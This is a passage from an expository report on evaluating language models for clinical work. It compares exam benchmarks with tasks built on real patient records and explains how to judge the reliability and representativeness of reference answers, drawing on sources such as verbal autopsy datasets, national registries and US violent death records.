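Both columns use the same patients, models and correct diagnoses, so the 11 to 13 point difference comes from having to gather the information. The models often skipped tests that clinical guidelines call for. OASST requested pancreatic enzyme tests for only 56.5% of the patients with pancreatitis, although their doctors had ordered them.

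However, the models did not always do better with more of the chart. Their answers changed with the amount of information and the order in which it arrived. Summarizing the case so far and giving the models only the abnormal blood results reduced some of these problems. Neither change adds any facts, so the models evidently had trouble with the volume of text. Clinicians easily skim past forty normal results, which exam questions rarely include.

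Four hospital doctors also diagnosed a sample of patients from the complete information. Three doctors in Germany averaged 87.5% and a more experienced one in the United States reached 92.5%, significantly better than any of the models. The use of real records doesn't fully explain this gap, even though open models of that generation had done well on licensing exams, because some of the failures had nothing to do with messy records. When the builders gave the models a blood result with its normal range and asked whether it was low, normal or high, Llama 2 Chat correctly identified only 26.5% of the low results. The task only requires comparing numbers, and a model that can't do it will have trouble with any case that includes laboratory values, real or invented.

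Scoring also caused problems. The medical model Meditron matched or beat the other models on three of the four conditions, but it diagnosed cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder) in only one patient who had it. For most of the others it answered "gallstones", the usual cause. That answer is incomplete, because a doctor would want to know whether the gallbladder was inflamed, but it is partly right, so a score of zero is too low.

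Real records can also make a question easier. In 791 of 957 radiology reports for patients with appendicitis, the radiologist wrote that the appendix was dilated, enlarged or full of fluid. That finding gives a model most of what it needs to make the diagnosis. All three models did best on appendicitis.

BRIDGE includes a task built from MIMIC-CDM and has much newer scores for it. On the April 2026 leaderboard, the top five models scored between 92 and 95 on this task. DeepSeek-R1 scored 92.6, nearly the same as its 92 on the licensing exam. BRIDGE puts all its input into a single prompt, so the models did not have to ask for tests, and their scores are best compared with the right-hand column above. Even so, a gap that looked like a basic weakness in 2024 has almost disappeared on this task, which still uses real patients' records. The task covers only four common conditions, a small part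 of emergency medicine, and a high score on it is little evidence of how well a model would diagnose rarer causes of abdominal pain.

### A correlation of 0.59

The best evidence that exam scores predict clinical performance comes from Kim and Yoon's *Questioning Our Questions* (2025). They collected 702 results for 85 models from 168 published studies, each of which had compared at least three models on a clinical task. They then compared the models' ranking on standard benchmarks with their ranking on each task, giving larger studies more weight. The rank correlation for MedQA was 0.59. Medical benchmarks correlated more strongly with one another, at about 0.79 on average.

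Kim and Yoon measured something different from Alaa and colleagues, so their correlation of 0.59 does not necessarily contradict the other study's result. Only a small part of what Kim and Yoon call real-world clinical performance came from hospital records. Clinical vignettes supplied 39% of the results, quizzes 23% and board exams 16%, so the correlation partly compares MedQA with other exams. Two-thirds of all the results came from multiple-choice questions. The vignette category includes some cases based on real patient data, but also published case reports and scenarios that a language model had invented.

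Their breakdown by source is more useful here than the headline figure:

| Source of the clinical task | Correlation with MedQA | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Board exams | 0.76 | 19 |
| Quizzes | 0.66 | 20 |
| Patients' frequent questions | 0.58 | 8 |
| Clinical vignettes | 0.54 | 34 |
| Other | 0.36 | 13 |

The correlation falls as the material gets less like an exam. A similar pattern appears when Kim and Yoon group the tasks by skill. MedQA scores predicted performance well on treatment questions (0.80) and diagnosis (0.70), less well on long-term management (0.48), and worst on extracting information from clinical text (0.28), which is the skill that reading a chart most obviously requires. Each figure is based on only a few tasks, five for treatment, so the exact values are uncertain, but the general direction fits the idea that exam scores are least informative about how well models read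 records.

The answer format seems to matter less for this purpose than one might expect. MedQA correlated at 0.60 with multiple-choice tasks and 0.55 with tasks that human experts rated. Answer options can raise every model's score by a similar amount and leave the models' order much the same. So the format could explain much of the drop in scores that Alaa and colleagues reported without explaining why the order changed.

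The 0.59 is itself uncertain, partly because each task had only 3.6 models on average. With three models and no ties, a rank correlation can take only four values: 1, 0.5, −0.5 and −1. Kim and Yoon also had to estimate 42% of the medical benchmark scores statistically, because nobody had published them. When they tested the method by hiding known scores and estimating them, the estimates were off by about 2 points on average.

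The range of models also affects the correlation. Kim and Yoon's list runs from small open models with 7 billion parameters to GPT-4o, and almost any test of language ability would rank GPT-4o above the small models. GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, correlated with clinical performance at 0.54, and HumanEval, a programming test, at 0.52. Much of the 0.59 therefore probably reflects general ability rather than anything specific to medicine. Alaa and colleagues compared a narrower group, in which at least four of the seven models have Llama in their names, and differences between similar models are harder for any test to predict. The interval around their −0.04 is so wide that the two studies may not disagree.

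Repeating either analysis with current models would be difficult because their exam scores are bunched near the top. eMarketer's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* reports a 2026 comparison in which Gemini led on licensing exam questions with 97.4%. On realistic healthcare conversations, GPT led with 88.0% and Gemini came second with 79.3%. When the best models get nearly every exam question right, a few ambiguous or faulty questions can change their ranking.

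### The part of the gap that records can close

Even a test with a perfect sample of real charts would leave out the people who use the model's answers. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much that matters, using data from a randomized trial of chatbots as medical assistants for the public (Andrew Bean and others, 2026). The models identified the right condition 95% of the time when they received complete descriptions written by doctors. Members of the public who consulted the same kind of model identified it 34% of the time, no better than people who had no chatbot.

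Raman and colleagues treat this gap of 61 points as a sum of broken assumptions. If R_B is performance on the benchmark and R_D is performance in use, then approximately

R_D − R_B = Σ Γₐ

where each Γₐ is the change in performance when assumption *a* no longer holds. They relaxed the assumptions one after another:

| Setting | Accuracy | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors write the description, one message | 95% | – |
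| Patients write it, one message | 83% | 12 |
| Patients and model exchange several messages | 64% | 19 |
| The person names the condition afterwards | 34% | 30 |

The first two losses, 31 points together, come from what they call task assumptions, which are about the model's inputs and outputs. Researchers can check these by collecting real conversations and comparing them with the benchmark's. The last 30 points come from outcome assumptions, which are about what people do with the output. *Healthcare benchmarks are only as good as their assumptions* (2026), a shorter article by the same team, gives the example of a patient who ignores a model's correct diagnosis of appendicitis. Test questions can't detect that failure, and measuring how often it happens requires an experiment with people.

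The numbers come from a single trial, and Raman and colleagues offer them as an illustration. How the 31 points divide between the two task assumptions depends on which one they relax first. The 30 points are what is left after the earlier steps, so they include anything those steps failed to capture. The gap also depends on what the trial measured. On where to seek care, such as staying at home or going to hospital, the models alone scored 56% and the people using them scored 44%, a gap of only 12 points.

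Real records can help with the task part if they contain the kind of input the tool will receive. Hospital charts would have done little for this trial, because the trouble began with how members of the public describe their symptoms, and charts contain clinicians' descriptions. A benchmark for a home chatbot needs real messages from patients, while one for a tool that reads charts for doctors can use real charts. But a fixed chart with one question still leaves out the exchange of several messages, so a builder has to add it, as MIMIC-CDM does by making the model request each result.

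Raman and colleagues propose that builders publish a BenchmarkCard, a short form that lists such assumptions. The builder fills it in once, recording the intended use, who wrote the examples, whether each example contains all the information needed, whether the model gets one message or several, whether its output counts as the final decision, and what outcome the benchmark measures. Someone who wants to use a model then checks which of these assumptions hold in their own setting. Nobody has yet shown that the cards improve decisions, but they take little effort to write.

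One of their examples shows how easy it is to overrate real records. They fill in a card with licensing exams as the benchmark and MIMIC-CDM as the deployment, and cite a drop of up to 15% between the two. But MIMIC-CDM is also a benchmark. It replays old cases and treats the model's answer as final, with no doctor deciding whether to accept it. On a card of its own, MIMIC-CDM would do better than an exam on the questions about complete information and repeated exchanges, but no differently on whether the model's output is the final decision.

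### Which comparisons isolate the records

None of the main comparisons changes the records alone:

| Comparison | What stays the same | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA and matched notes | Models, the drug or diagnosis in the answer | Patient, question, answer options, amount of text |
| Licensing exam and BRIDGE | Model | Tasks, languages, scoring, text |
| MIMIC-CDM, all at once and step by step | Patients, models, diagnoses | How the information arrives |
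| BRIDGE with and without examples | Records, questions, models | The instructions |
| Doctors' and patients' descriptions in the trial | Medical conditions | Who describes the case |

The first two comparisons are the ones people cite as evidence about real records, but they are the least controlled. The next two are well controlled, but they use real records on both sides. They show that gathering information and knowing the annotators' conventions each account for more than ten points, which is a reason to doubt that the records alone produce gaps of 40 or 50 points.

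The trial comes closest to testing this. Scores fell from 95% to 83% when an untrained person described the case without a doctor tidying up the description first. This is some evidence that imperfect input lowers scores, but a worried person's message has different faults from a chart, and the patients in the trial's cases were invented.

The missing experiment for charts would not be hard to run. A clinician could take the bleeding man's chart and write a clean summary containing every fact in it that bears on the question, including the conflict over which blood thinner he takes. Each model would then answer the same question about both versions, with the same answer options or none, and the same marking. Since the patient and the facts are the same, any difference in score would come from how the chart presents them. Repeating this for a few hundred charts, and scoring clear and ambiguous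 questions separately, would also show whether scores drop on all kinds of question or mainly on some. Experiments that reword cases in controlled ways use the same logic.

A small change would make some existing studies more informative. In Alaa and colleagues' experiment, the models could answer MedQA without the answer options, or each note could come with options like the exam's. Either change would take almost no extra work and would remove the most obvious confound, so the remaining drop in score would be a better estimate of how much harder real notes are. The experiment should also use current models, since several failures in the older studies, like misreading a blood result printed beside its normal range, reflect the limits of 2023 models more than the difficulty of hospital charts.

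## How to judge whether a source's recorded answers are reliable

People who build benchmarks from case records usually take each answer from something already on file, such as a discharge diagnosis, a billing code or a cause of death. That entry can be wrong, as the note about the surgeon's staples was. People who maintain large record collections often call their data "validated", but they use the word for anything from having a coding manual to having biopsy results.

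### From a manual to independent evidence

Many collections depend on abstractors, trained people who read case records and code them into fixed variables under a written manual. There are several ways to keep their work reliable, listed here from weakest to strongest:

| What the custodians do | What it helps with | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Write a coding manual | Coders share the same definitions | Coders may not follow it |
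| Train the coders | Coders read the manual the same way | Nobody has measured how much they still differ |
| Have two people code a sample of cases | The rate of disagreement becomes known | Most cases still depend on one person's reading |
| Have two people code every case and settle their disagreements | One coder's slips come to light | Both coders can make the same mistake |
| Compare the answers with independent evidence | Shared mistakes come to light | The evidence may be wrong, or exist only for some cases |

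A manual for charts like the bleeding man's might include a rule that abstractors list a drug as current only if a pharmacy dispensed it in the past 30 days. That rule defines "takes warfarin", but it doesn't show how often abstractors apply it correctly. The first useful number is *inter-rater agreement*, how often people who code the same case independently give the same answer. Many sources measure it only on a sample, such as 5% of cases for US violent death records.

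In the Million Death Study, a survey of causes of death in India, two specially trained physicians independently code the cause of each death from a written interview with the family. Jeblee, Gomes and colleagues (2019) report in *Automatically determining cause of death from verbal autopsy narratives* that the two codes initially differ in about 30% of records. The physicians then try to reconcile their codes without knowing each other's identity. If they still disagree (about 15%), a third, senior physician decides. This last step, called *adjudication*, settles disagreements to reach one reference answer. Although the procedure is thorough, all three physicians read the same interview, and usually nobody knows the true cause of death.

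The level of checking can also vary within one source. *Improving methods to measure comparable mortality by cause (IMMCMC)* (Hazard, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2021) describes a dataset of 3,512 hospital deaths from three countries. In the Philippines and Papua New Guinea, two physicians reviewed each medical record and a third settled their disagreements. In Bangladesh, which supplied 1,070 of the deaths, one physician decided each case alone.

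### Correcting agreement for chance

When nearly every case has the same answer, coders will agree most of the time even if they code carelessly. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases on which the coders agree. p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance if each coder gave the same number of yeses and noes but assigned them to cases at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

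Suppose two abstractors read 1,000 emergency charts and record whether a drug interaction caused the visit:

| | Second coder: yes | Second coder: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First coder: yes | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| First coder: no | 10 | 970 | 980 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

They agree on 980 charts, so p_o = 0.98. Each says "yes" to 2% of charts, so by chance they would both say "yes" to 0.02 × 0.02 of them and both say "no" to 0.98 × 0.98, which gives p_e = 0.9608. Then

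κ = (0.98 − 0.9608) / (1 − 0.9608) = 0.0192 / 0.0392 ≈ 0.49

So the coders agree on 98% of charts, but that is only about halfway from chance to perfect agreement. Suppose they also record whether the patient is over 65, each says "yes" for half the charts, and they again disagree on 20. Raw agreement is still 98%, but p_e is only 0.5, so kappa is 0.96.

Someone using these charts to write test questions about drug interactions would probably start with the 20 that the first coder marked "yes", but the second coder rejected half of those. The 98% agreement comes almost entirely from the other charts, which the test builder wouldn't use.

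When an answer is rare, a few charts can change kappa a lot. If the coders had disagreed on 10 charts instead of 20, with each still marking 20 "yes", kappa would have been 0.74. It is therefore best to have the four counts as well as kappa. A small sample makes kappa even less stable. If only 50 of the 1,000 charts (5%) had a second coder, each coder would have marked about one "yes" in that sample, far too few to judge their agreement on drug interactions.

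Reliability has to be judged separately for each variable. An average over all the variables in a source will include many easy ones, such as age and sex, and can look excellent even when the variable that supplies the reference answers is unreliable. Breaking agreement down by type of case can also help. *Factors Associated with Physician Agreement on Verbal Autopsy* used kappa, among other methods, to examine whether features of the death or of the relative interviewed were associated with more disagreement across more than 27,000 child deaths in the Million Death Study. With few exceptions, the kappa analysis found no specific factor associated with disagreement.

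With more than two coders, the agreement rate depends heavily on how agreement is defined. In *A comparison of physicians and medical assistants in interpreting verbal autopsy interviews*, three physicians each assigned a cause to the same 365 newborn deaths in Bangladesh. At least two of them agreed in 93% of cases, but all three agreed in only 42%. The 93% is weaker evidence of reliability than it may seem, because three physicians form three pairs, any of which could match by chance. If they guessed at random among five equally likely causes, at least two would match 52% of the time (1 − 4/5 × 3/5).

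### Deaths with confirmed causes

Checking recorded answers against independent evidence takes much more work. The best example in death investigation is the Population Health Metrics Research Consortium (PHMRC) dataset, which is used to test *verbal autopsy*. In a verbal autopsy, an interviewer asks relatives or carers about a dead person's symptoms and final illness, and a physician or a computer program infers the cause of death. Health agencies rely on this method where many people die without seeing a doctor.

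Earlier studies had tested verbal autopsy against the causes of death that hospitals had recorded. But many of those hospitals kept poor records and had few diagnostic tests, so the studies were comparing two unreliable methods. Murray, Lopez and colleagues (2011), in *Population Health Metrics Research Consortium gold standard verbal autopsy validation study*, call this convergent validity, meaning that two imperfect measures agree. To establish criterion validity instead, they needed deaths whose causes were known with much more confidence.

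Before any fieldwork, a committee of physicians wrote down what evidence would establish each of 53 causes of death in adults, 27 in children and 13 in newborns, plus stillbirth. For breast cancer, level 1, the strictest standard, required a tissue or cell sample that confirmed the disease. Level 2A accepted a mammogram together with scans showing that the cancer had spread, and level 2B accepted treatment at a recognized cancer unit if the basis for the original diagnosis was no longer available. According to *Using verbal autopsy to measure causes of death*, a later comparison of methods on the same data, preset criteria have an advantage over asking physicians to judge from the records, because individual judgement varies with the physician's biases and the tests available.

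Reviewers then searched hospital records at six sites for deaths that met the criteria: Andhra Pradesh and Uttar Pradesh in India, Bohol in the Philippines, Dar es Salaam and Pemba Island in Tanzania, and Mexico City with the neighbouring state of Morelos. The reviewers had two days of training, a pocket guide to the criteria and a standard form for extracting the evidence. Procedures still differed between sites. In Bohol, two study physicians reviewed the forms. On Pemba, where most facilities had no certified doctor, a computer program picked out the deaths that met the criteria.

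Finally, interviewers who did not know the cause of death visited the families after a mourning period, which ranged from six days in Bohol to six months in Mexico. The interviews took 45 minutes on average. The final dataset covered 12,542 deaths, each with an interview and a cause that met the criteria.

Level 1 evidence supported 88% of the deaths, but for some causes it was much rarer:

| Cause of death | Deaths | Share at level 1 |
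|---|---|---|
| Drowning (adults) | 106 | 100% |
| Heart attack (adults) | 400 | 94% |
| Stroke (adults) | 630 | 60% |
| Pneumonia (adults) | 539 | 58% |
| Asthma (adults) | 47 | 28% |
| Cirrhosis (adults) | 313 | 26% |
| Measles (children) | 23 | 0% |

A benchmark on liver disease would therefore have much weaker reference answers than the 88% suggests.

The reviewers determined these causes mostly from hospital records and consulted autopsy reports only where these existed, though later papers sometimes imply that the causes came from autopsies. *From Narratives to Numbers* (Fan, Visokay and colleagues, 2024), for example, describes them as ground truth from "traditional autopsies". Murray and colleagues note that autopsies in rich countries have contradicted doctors' diagnoses in up to 25% of cases, but that hospitals tend to perform autopsies on puzzling deaths. After allowing for that,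 autopsies and diagnoses agree more than 90% of the time. Agreement is probably higher for deaths that met the strict criteria, although nobody tested this on the dataset itself.

A well-supported answer still depends on the definitions used. Under the PHMRC rules, a baby born before 33 weeks who died of another documented condition could count as a death from preterm delivery. The international rules for coding deaths generally reserve prematurity for cases with no other known condition. Byass (2014), in *Usefulness of the Population Health Metrics Research Consortium gold standard verbal autopsy*, considers neither approach necessarily right or wrong. But a model that has learned the international rules would lose marks on these cases unless the question explained the PHMRC definition.

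### What the families said

At the end of each interview, the interviewer asked the relative to describe the illness and death in their own words. These answers are the most interesting part of the interview for work with a language model. The field teams transcribed them and translated them into English. One analyst then read them all and replaced the names of people, places and hospitals with labels by hand. *A de-identified database of 11,979 verbal autopsy open-ended responses* (Flaxman, Harman and colleagues, 2018) released the results. The analyst first removed dates entirely, but this hid how long an illness had lasted, so the final version removes only the year.

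The language in these accounts is unedited. One woman was "bumped by a motorcycle which seened like it had no lights". The relative of a man with a head injury described an operation, a fever and a cough, then said the accident alone had not killed him, because he also had kidney disease.

Many narratives contain very little information. *LAVA* (Chen, McCormick and colleagues, 2025) found narratives in 87% of the cases it examined, with a median length of 234 characters, or about two sentences. Adult narratives averaged 175 words in Bohol and 12 in Dar es Salaam, where every adult case had one. Fan and colleagues used GPT-4 to classify 6,763 narratives, and it did not assign a cause to 1,503 of them. The researchers read those 1,503 and found nothing that would help identify a cause. The most common, which appeared 178 times, recorded only that "the interviewee thanked the interviewer".

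The causes of death for those 1,503 people may be as certain as any in the dataset, but nobody could work them out from the narratives. Even when an answer is reliable, the builder has to check separately that the text contains enough information to reach it. Given both the narrative and the interview's long symptom questionnaire, GPT-5 still named the right cause for only about half of the adults.

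In other cases the interview contradicts the hospital. Byass found that, of 458 women whose recorded cause of death was maternal, 90 had not been pregnant at death or in the six weeks before, according to their families. Of 1,001 babies whom the hospitals recorded as stillborn, 147 were born alive according to the interviews. The data don't show which side made the mistake, or whether some families chose to tell a different story. Byass has an interest in the matter because he developed a rival method of interpreting such interviews, but anyone can check these counts in the public data. He suggests that an expert panel could remove contradictory cases before anyone uses the data to build new methods. For a benchmark, it would be better to keep and label these cases, since real interviews contain such conflicts, but exclude them from any score that assumes the recorded cause is right.

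### When physicians agree on the wrong cause

The PHMRC causes of death come from hospital evidence, so they can be used to test the usual way of setting reference answers, which is to ask physicians. In *Performance of physician-certified verbal autopsies* (2011), Lozano, Lopez and colleagues had 24 trained physicians read the interviews and fill in death certificates. Each interview went to one physician without any information about medical care, so the family's narrative and any hospital papers or death certificate the family had kept were removed. For half of the interviews, another physician read the full version.

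| Age group | Without information about medical care | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 30% | 45% |
| Children | 36% | 48% |
| Newborns | 28% | 33% |

These are the shares of causes that the physicians got right, corrected for guessing. The correction makes little difference for adults, who had 34 possible causes.

Lozano and colleagues also sent a tenth of the interviews to a second physician at the same site, and to a third if the first two disagreed. They give no figures for this, but report that the extra physicians did not improve the results and sometimes made them worse. Extra information did help, and for adults it doubled the odds that a physician would name the right cause.

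A likely reason is that all the readers worked from the same interview, so one misleading detail could mislead them all. Byass found that families reported breathing problems in 66% of the deaths he examined, though only 18% had a respiratory cause. Families also reported breathing problems for 67% of the adults who died of something else. He suggests that some relatives had seen the patient on oxygen and taken it as a sign of trouble breathing. Two physicians who read about fever and breathlessness may well both write "pneumonia", and a third would have no reason to object. Their kappa would be high even if the diagnosis was wrong.

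Newborn deaths show how large the gap between agreement and accuracy might be. In the Bangladeshi study, at least two of three physicians agreed on the cause of 93% of newborn deaths. Those deaths had no confirmed causes in that comparison, so the 93% doesn't measure how many of the agreed answers were correct. The physicians who read the PHMRC interviews scored at most 33% on newborns. The two studies covered different deaths and used different lists of causes, so the difference between the two figures doesn't measure that gap.

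Comparing answers with outside evidence can also mislead if the evidence isn't independent of them. For children, physicians were more likely to match the confirmed cause when it met only the weaker level 2 criteria. Lozano and colleagues think this may be because some level 2 diagnoses rest on a clinical history without laboratory confirmation, and an interview gives physicians the same kind of information.

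Low agreement is a useful warning, since two coders who give different answers can't both be right when only one answer is correct. High agreement rules out carelessness and vague definitions, but showing that the answers are true takes information the coders didn't have.

### The price of confirmed answers

The PHMRC team could confirm causes of death because the people died in health facilities with laboratories and scanners, but verbal autopsy is mostly needed for people who die at home. McCormick, Li and colleagues (2014), in *Probabilistic Cause-of-death Assignment using Verbal Autopsies*, consider the two groups of deaths not comparable. According to Jeblee and colleagues, this is partly because people who reach a hospital differ from those who die at home in education, access to care and the types of infection they have.

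Some of the differences are easy to correct. Hospitals see a different mix of causes of death, so Murray and colleagues drew 500 test sets from their data, each with a different mix, to keep a method from doing well just because one mix suited it. They also released a version without the family's account of medical care, to imitate a death that no doctor attended. Neither step can undo the effect of treatment on the course of an illness or add people who died instantly in accidents, who are missing from the data. Relatives who have talked to doctors may also remember symptoms differently, although Murray and colleagues know of no direct evidence that they do.

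The criteria narrowed the selection further, since fewer than a third of hospital deaths met them, even in the most sophisticated hospitals. The remaining deaths have good documentation and a clear diagnosis, so a benchmark built from them will probably be easier than ordinary practice and will have few cases where the doctors were unsure.

The Million Death Study, by contrast, covers the kind of deaths for which people use verbal autopsy, but its reference answers are physicians' opinions. Jeblee and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that nobody can ever know the true cause of most such deaths. In *Bayesian Nested Latent Class Models for Cause-of-Death Assignment using Verbal Autopsies*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2023) write that local deaths with known causes are "extremely rare" where verbal autopsy is in use. A builder could use both sources, as long as they report accuracy on the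 confirmed hospital deaths separately from agreement with physicians on the home deaths.

Post-mortem examinations would give stronger evidence than hospital records. CODA, a project developing an AI tool to determine causes of death in poor countries, trains and tests its models on deaths confirmed by such examinations, according to SciDev.Net's *AI tool targets death data gaps in poor regions* (2026). Philip Setel of Vital Strategies, which leads the project, acknowledges that the examinations are costly and limited in scale.

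### Checking registries against charts

Few sources are checked as closely as the PHMRC deaths. Researchers often use a simpler method to check patient registries, the national databases in which hospitals record a code for each diagnosis. They review the charts of a sample of patients with a certain code and calculate the share who had the condition, which is called the *positive predictive value*.

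*Diagnostic accuracy in the Swedish national patient register* gathers 89 validation studies of Sweden's registry. *The predictive value of ICD-10 diagnostic coding* (Thygesen, Christiansen and colleagues, 2011) reviews 50 hospital contacts for each of 19 serious conditions in Denmark's registry. *Time trends in incidence of pilonidal sinus disease from 1996 to 2021* includes a check of one diagnosis in the Danish registry, a skin problem near the tailbone. *Predictors and temporal trend of flu vaccination in auto-immune rheumatic diseases* cites a summary of validation studies of CPRD, Britain's main research database of family doctors' records.

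| Source | What reviewers checked | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Swedish registry, diagnoses | Results of many studies | Median 84% (middle half: 72–93%) |
| Swedish registry, surgical procedures | Results of many studies | Median 97% (middle half: 86–99%) |
| Danish registry, 19 conditions | 950 records | 98% |
| Danish registry, pilonidal sinus disease | 110 patients | 98% |
| CPRD, 183 conditions | Results of many studies | Median 89% |

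These percentages limit how well a benchmark score can measure accuracy. If 84% of the recorded diagnoses are right and the builder uses them all as reference answers, a model that always gave the true diagnosis would score about 84%, and a model that copied the hospital's mistakes could score higher.

Results vary between conditions, which the overall figures don't show. In the Danish review, the lowest result was 82%, for a form of diabetes. That figure is uncertain because the review covered only 50 records per condition (95% interval 69% to 91%). In Sweden, records of surgical procedures are more reliable than records of diagnoses, perhaps because whether a surgeon removed an appendix is less open to opinion than why a patient was short of breath.

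A chart review tests whether the code matches the chart, so it can confirm a wrong code if the chart is also wrong. The problem is worse if the reviewer made the original entry. In many British studies, researchers asked a patient's family doctor to confirm the diagnosis but usually didn't report how the doctor checked it. *Identification of mental health and quality of life outcomes*, a systematic review, points out that a doctor who only rereads the same record will nearly always confirm the diagnosis, so the result overstates the records' accuracy.

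A source's *sensitivity*, the share of true cases it recorded, shows how often diagnoses are missing, which positive predictive value does not. The Swedish review found a median sensitivity of 73% for diagnoses and procedures, measured against other registers and patient groups. The British review found that researchers rarely measured sensitivity. If a registry misses a quarter of cases, the absence of a code is a poor reason to mark "no" as the correct answer.

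Some apparent errors come from timing. *Cancer of unknown primary*, a Danish study, contrasts the national patient registry, which holds the most likely diagnosis at discharge, with the national cancer register, which also records which investigations confirmed the cancer. Those investigations may come after discharge, so the two entries can differ and each still be correct for its date. The discharge diagnosis is the right answer to a question about what a doctor should have concluded at discharge, but a question about what the patient actually had needs the cancer register's entry.

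### Questions to ask of a source's documentation

- Who recorded the answer, when, and what information did they have?
- How many cases did a second person code without seeing the first person's answer?
- What is the agreement on the variable that will supply the reference answers, and are the underlying counts available?
- Did the person who settled disagreements have any evidence that the coders lacked?
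- Has anyone compared the answers with evidence from outside the record, and how strong was it for each type of case?
- Which cases dropped out because that evidence was missing?
- Has anyone looked for cases that the source failed to record?
- Can a competent person reach the recorded answer from the text that the model will see?

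## How to judge whether a source represents practice across regions

A source can have well-confirmed answers and still represent ordinary practice poorly. Charts from one Boston teaching hospital, for example, include few of the kinds of patients or local abbreviations found in a rural clinic's charts. A benchmark builder can judge how closely a source resembles the work a model is meant for by checking whose cases it includes, how common each condition is among them, and which settings are missing.

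The bleeding man's chart would look different elsewhere. A pharmacist on night duty in the emergency department might have corrected his medication list before the doctor saw him. Where doctors mostly prescribe newer blood thinners such as apixaban, few patients would have a problem with warfarin. A source that covered only admitted patients would leave out those whom a clinic treated and sent home.

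### Comparing vignettes with a year of triage contacts

Benchmark builders rarely publish a comparison between their cases and the population those cases came from. *Generating Population-Linked Case Vignettes From Nationwide Triage Data* (Seidel, Steiger and colleagues, 2026) includes one for Germany's medical on-call service, which people contact about problems that seem urgent but not life-threatening. Patients can reach the service by phone, online, or at a counter shared with a hospital emergency department. All three routes use versions of the same software, which asks standard questions and recommends how soon the patient needs care.

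The service recorded 3.2 million of these assessments in the year from November 2023. Seidel and colleagues drew a random sample of 50,000 and used a language model to turn each set of answers into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A program then grouped similar assessments. The researchers kept groups with at least 30 members, and smaller groups if they contained only emergencies. The 514 remaining groups covered 96.8% of the sample. For each group, the program started from a real assessment and adjusted its answers to make it more complete and more typical of the group. A language model then rewrote the result as a short text.

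Each vignette has a weight, the number of assessments in its group. If *wᵢ* is the weight of vignette *i*, and *sᵢ* is 1 when a tool handles it correctly and 0 otherwise, then

weighted accuracy = Σ *wᵢsᵢ* / Σ *wᵢ*

Weighting each vignette by the number of assessments it stands for gives an estimate of how many patients a tool would handle correctly, which an ordinary average over vignettes doesn't. Suppose a tool fails on a vignette that stands for 1,000 of the 50,000 assessments. Its weighted accuracy falls by about 2 points, while its ordinary average falls by only 0.2. If the vignette stands for ten assessments, weighted accuracy falls by just 0.02 points, even though those ten people may be having heart attacks. A builder should therefore report both figures.

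The weighted vignettes resembled the sample fairly well, but they clearly overrepresented women (by 13.5%), people aged 14 to 49 (by 8.0%), and the urgency level "As soon as possible" (by 6.6%). They covered 101 of the 121 symptoms in the sample. Each missing symptom occurred in fewer than 0.5% of assessments, though 0.5% of 3.2 million contacts a year is 16,000. When Seidel and colleagues compared the vignettes with the whole year's records, 90.1% of assessments matched at least one vignette and about 317,000 matched none.

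Even a perfect match would represent only people who use this service, not those who call an ambulance at once, wait to see a family doctor or never ask for help. The vignettes also include answers to an average of 4.3 more triage questions than the real assessments in their groups, so they are more complete than what the service receives. To keep the gaps in the real data, a builder could use the same groups and weights but choose the real assessment closest to the center of each group. Either way, doctors would need to review the cases, which they had not yet done for these vignettes.

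### Published cases

Cases from a medical journal can't be given weights like these, because editors don't draw them from a defined population. *AI CONSILIUM* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark for medical second opinions built from 300 cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The cases are complex, all have a final diagnosis, and they come from a long-running series based on patients at Massachusetts General Hospital.

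Difficult cases suit this purpose better than a random sample would, since people rarely need a second opinion about an ordinary cold. But the collection isn't typical even of difficult cases, because it includes only solved ones, and some patients who seek a second opinion never get a clear diagnosis. A model may also learn to favor rare diseases in every question, which would lead to errors in a clinic where most patients with a cough have a viral infection. Scores on these 300 cases can help compare models on hard problems, but they can't be used to estimate how many patients a model would diagnose correctly.

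### Violent deaths in the United States

The National Violent Death Reporting System (NVDRS) comes much closer to covering a whole country. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) set it up in 2002 to collect information on suicides, homicides, killings by police, accidental gun deaths and deaths of undetermined intent. States joined gradually, and by 2018 all 50 took part, along with Washington, D.C. and Puerto Rico. According to *Supervised Natural Language Processing Classification of Violent Death Narratives* (Parker, 2025), reports are now available for nearly every violent death in the country.

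Each state has its own trained abstractors, who collect death certificates, police reports, toxicology results and the files of coroners or medical examiners. For each death they fill in over 600 variables and usually write two short narratives, one based on the police investigation and one on the coroner's or medical examiner's. These narratives are summaries written for research, typically 150 to 300 words long, so they have already lost some of the disorder of the original files. Because the same abstractors write the narratives and code the variables, a fact they overlook may be missing from both.

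The CDC supplies a common manual and training and reviews the states' data before release. But a second person codes only 5% of cases, and abstractors can only summarize what local officials send them. *Research utility and limitations of textual data* (Dang, Kahsay and colleagues, 2023) reviews 111 studies that used the narratives and finds that researchers often complained of uneven narratives and missing details. It traces many of the problems to the fragmented US system for investigating deaths. Some states have one central office, others leave the work to local ones, and officials' training and funding vary.

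A source that covers the whole country today may have older data that overrepresents some regions. *A natural language processing approach to detect inconsistencies in death investigation notes* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) uses records of suicides from 2003 to 2020 and lists how many each state had for the variable on mental health crises. Maryland had 4,326, Texas had 411 despite having about five times as many people, and Florida had none. A random sample of these records would mostly reflect the states that joined early or sent complete files.

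### Whose narratives are missing or short

Coverage can also be uneven within a state. Mezuk, Kalesnikava and colleagues (2021), in *Not discussed*, examined the narratives for 233,108 suicides and deaths of undetermined intent from 2003 to 2017. They counted narratives under 31 characters as missing because these were usually blank or contained something like "N/A". By this definition, 19.8% of deaths had no police narrative and 5.2% had no coroner or medical examiner narrative.

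Their counts show a large difference by place of death:

| Place of death | Deaths | No police narrative | No coroner or medical examiner narrative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home | 128,517 | 16% | 5% |
| Hospital | 40,215 | 27% | 6% |
| Hospice or long-term care | 2,117 | 58% | 10% |
| Elsewhere | 60,327 | 19% | 5% |

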